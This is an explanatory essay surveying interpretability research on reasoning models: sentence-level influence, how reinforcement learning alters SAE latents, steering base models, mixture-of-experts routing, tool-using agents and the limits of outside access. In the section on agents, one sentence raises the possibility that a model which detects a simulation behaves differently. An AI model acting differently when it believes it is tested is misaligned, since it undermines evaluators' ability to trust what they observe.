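By this measure, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations. A simpler method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer, ranked calculations highest. The difference makes sense because the answer can depend on a calculation that the plan had already made inevitable.

Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. But the attention a sentence received from them was only weakly related to its measured effect on later sentences (average rank correlation 0.22). Plans probably affect later steps partly through these heads, but these results don't show what information the heads carry or how the model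 uses it.

These results come from 20 answers to ten maths problems. The answers averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. If continuations average about half that length, generating 100 for each sentence in an answer takes roughly 144 × 100 × 2,100, or 30 million tokens. This maps which sentences influenced the final answer and each other. To explain how the model produced an important sentence, researchers would still need something like an attribution graph for its tokens.

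### What reinforcement learning changes

Researchers can study the effects of reinforcement learning by comparing a model before and after it. Since separately trained SAEs learn different latents, one option is a crosscoder, which reconstructs both models' activations from one set of latents, each with a separate direction for each model. If d_base and d_tuned are those directions, the score

$$\frac{\lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}{\lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert d_{\text{tuned}} \rVert_1}$$

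is 0.5 for a latent that contributes equally to both models and 1 for one found only in the trained model.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same data, once with reinforcement learning and once by having them copy worked solutions. Most latents scored near 0.5 in both cases, but copying produced more specialised new latents, and produced them early in training. Copying also damaged other abilities more. Qwen3-4B's score on a set of science questions rose from 78.5 to 89.5 percent with reinforcement learning and fell to 51.8 percent with copying. Shi and colleagues report that disabling a small set of latents made the reinforcement-trained models generalise worse, while strengthening the same latents improved the original models.

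*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found a similar contrast among attention heads. About 68 percent of the heads in one circuit remained in it after reinforcement learning, compared with 52 percent after training on worked examples. But a model can keep most of its parts and use them differently, so these overlaps don't show how much its computations have changed.

Some of the changes from reinforcement learning affect little more than presentation. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained one SAE on activations from 13 checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a late layer, where the changes were largest, reinforcement learning substantially changed only about ten latents. Many of the latents it strengthened represented features such as step breaks and mathematical formatting, while those it weakened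 related more to the content of the problems. Adding the directions of the strengthened latents to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5 to 19.2 percent, about as much as the training had. Accuracy without regard to formatting changed much less.

But when training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy ignoring formatting rose from 30 to 40.8 percent. Short experiments may therefore make the changes look more superficial than they are. Frontier models presumably go through far more reinforcement learning, so the slower improvements may matter more in them.

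### Learning when to use a skill

The most ambitious claim is that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by trying to reproduce the effect of training from a few components.

Researchers averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained an SAE with only 5 to 15 latents on the averages. Each latent corresponded to a type of step, such as checking a result. For each type, the researchers learned a steering direction in the base model, the version from before the reasoning training. They then had the base model generate the answers. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the SAE on the reasoning model's activations to select a type of step and steered the base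 model in the corresponding direction.

For models trained with reinforcement learning, this steering recovered about 76 percent of the improvement on three sets of maths problems while changing only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For distilled models, it recovered about 11 percent. Steering with random directions made the base model worse, and choosing the type of step at random reduced the recovery to between 20 and 28 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use its skills, while distillation also changes the skills. If they are right, the sentence-level results from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B may not apply to models that learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

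The average of 76 percent hides a difference between small and large models:

| Parameters | School maths problems | Competition problems (MATH500) | Other competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| 1.5 billion | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| 7 billion | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| 32 billion | 94% | 60% | 49% |

On the two harder sets, the method recovered about 93 percent of the improvement for the two smaller models and 52 percent for the two larger ones. Training also improved the larger models more. On MATH500, it raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 61 to 96 percent, while steering the base model raised it to 82 percent. Larger models may learn more than timing, or a few steering directions may be too crude to reproduce what they learn. Because the method recovered less of the improvement on harder problems as models grew, the 76 percent figure may not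 hold for a frontier model.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found similar evidence using only model outputs. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 competition problems from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the base model generate the text, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed. These substitutions affected about 4 percent of positions and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

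These results make it plausible that the base model already has most of the necessary skills. But in both studies, the trained model ran alongside the base model and determined when to intervene. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it did so about 250 times in an average answer of 6,200 tokens. The hard part of reasoning may be determining when to check a result or abandon a plan, and neither study explains how the trained model does this.

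Other studies could miss such decisions because of which tokens they examine. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that training small models on Tic-Tac-Toe changed which features dominated in the middle layers but added no information about the game's concepts. It examined only the last token of the prompt, so it could not detect a mechanism that forms while the model reasons. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) made more progress on a narrower effect, a change in how models respond when their reasoning section is left empty. It traced the change to the few attention heads that attend to that section.

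### Where tokens go in a mixture of experts

The router in a mixture-of-experts model typically scores every expert and picks the few with the highest scores. In the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's activation, like a linear probe's score, so an SAE can split it into contributions from the active latents and the reconstruction error. In principle, researchers could use these contributions to find which latents led the router to pick a particular expert. This should be easier than explaining attention scores, which depend on pairs of latents.

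A small error in the SAE's reconstruction can send a token through completely different weights, because the router either chooses an expert or doesn't. Suppose the router chooses one expert, and expert A scores 1.00 while expert B scores 0.98. If the SAE's error accounts for 0.05 of A's score and none of B's, the reconstruction gives A only 0.95, and the token goes to B.

Goodfire lists mixture-of-experts layers among the reasons frontier models are harder to interpret. Its SAE for Kimi K2 Thinking does not explain why the router selects particular experts, because the engineers recorded activations after each layer had combined its experts' outputs.

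Researchers also don't know whether experts have roles that people can describe. inneratom-ai's experiments suggest that the router's sorting of tokens can make the experts' neurons look more specialised than they are. To check, researchers could send the same tokens to other experts and measure how much worse the model performs. Even a good description of each expert might not explain the layer, because experts work in combination, and a layer that chooses 8 of 256 experts has about 400 trillion possible combinations.

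Dan Balsam of Goodfire argues in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution that every model is in effect a sparse mixture of experts, because only a small part of it matters for any one token. If he is right, routers are a good place to start studying this selection, since they make some of it explicit.

### Acting with tools

If an agent writes a note to a file and reads it two hours later, after the original text has dropped out of its context, no activation connects the two events. An attribution graph for the later action would end at the words of the note, and researchers would need a separate explanation of why the agent wrote them. If several agents share the file, researchers might have to look for that explanation in a different agent.

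Rerunning a model is also harder when it acts as an agent. Bogdan and colleagues could restart a maths answer from any sentence because they only had to restore the text. To restart an agent from its fiftieth action, researchers would have to restore every file, program and website it had used. They can do this in a simulation, but a model that detects the simulation may behave differently.

Goodfire has steered Kimi K2 Thinking mid-reasoning, which could help test explanations of an agent's behavior. Balsam thinks steering is good evidence that a mechanism matters, but he calls it "cheating" as a solution because the real goal is a model whose own parts respond correctly without outside help. He also speculates that a recent incident at OpenAI came from training cooperating agents with a shared reward, but this is not a finding from inside the models.

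### Abilities that small models lack

A small model that cannot do research-level mathematics has no working mechanism for it for researchers to study. They might explain everything the small model does and still learn nothing about how a larger model finds a new proof. By this argument, researchers cannot extrapolate results from small models to such abilities, even if reconstruction error or readability changes smoothly with size.

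Sharkey and colleagues give a reason to think a model that outperforms mathematicians might rely on concepts they don't have. A small transformer trained on modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock, learned to use Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as people normally would. Researchers understood its method only in retrospect. If a model relied on concepts that people don't have, the usual way of labelling its latents would fail, because it depends on someone recognising what the examples that activate a latent have in common.

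The best reply is that new abilities may be built from familiar parts. A model could become able to solve long problems just by making each step more reliable. If a proof takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it completes the proof with probability

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$$

At 99 percent per step, the probability is about 0.61. The ability would seem to appear suddenly, but the model would be using the same steps as before. Researchers could study those steps in smaller models.

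Experiments support the idea that models can combine familiar skills in new ways. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two existing problems, then tested them on problems made by joining three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 69 percent, compared with 40 percent after training on the original problems. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 78 percent, compared with 58 percent.

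However, a model can have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, gave three small models artificial tasks that combined several basic skills. Some versions could perform every skill reliably but did not improve with reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for the training to reward. After a modest number of worked examples showed them how to combine the skills, reinforcement learning helped substantially. Researchers therefore can't determine from a catalogue of a model's parts whether it will be able to combine them.

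Both studies measured what models can do, so they don't show that large models use the same internal parts as small ones. Researchers could test this by finding the mechanism for one mathematical step in a small model, locating its counterpart in a larger one, and checking whether the larger model relies on it when solving a problem the small model can't. Chen and colleagues' maps between models might help locate the counterpart, although features transferred unevenly even between models of similar size. If the test succeeded for many steps, researchers would still have to explain how the larger model selects and arranges them, which could be most of the work.

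### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone with enough computing power can study the internals of an open-weight model. The most capable models are closed, so outsiders can study only their behaviour and whatever the developers publish. Nathan Labenz, who hosts *The Cognitive Revolution*, raised this problem with Balsam, pointing out that no open-weight model has gone through reinforcement learning as intensive as that used at the frontier.

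Balsam replied that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, and cited Goodfire's work on Kimi K3 and GLM. Goodfire sells tools for research on such models, so it has a commercial interest in this answer. He may still be right about overall ability, and if so, outsiders could study many frontier abilities after a delay. But two models with similar test scores can have learned in different ways, as Venhoff and colleagues found with distillation and reinforcement learning. If closed models owe their lead to more reinforcement learning, open models may lack the changes that researchers most want to explain.

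Scale is still an obstacle, as well as access. The largest models that Venhoff and colleagues compared had 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion. Outsiders could learn a lot by repeating such comparisons on the largest open models, if the developers also released the versions from before reinforcement learning. Developers of closed models already have both versions, so they could run the same comparison and publish how much of the improvement it recovers without releasing any weights.
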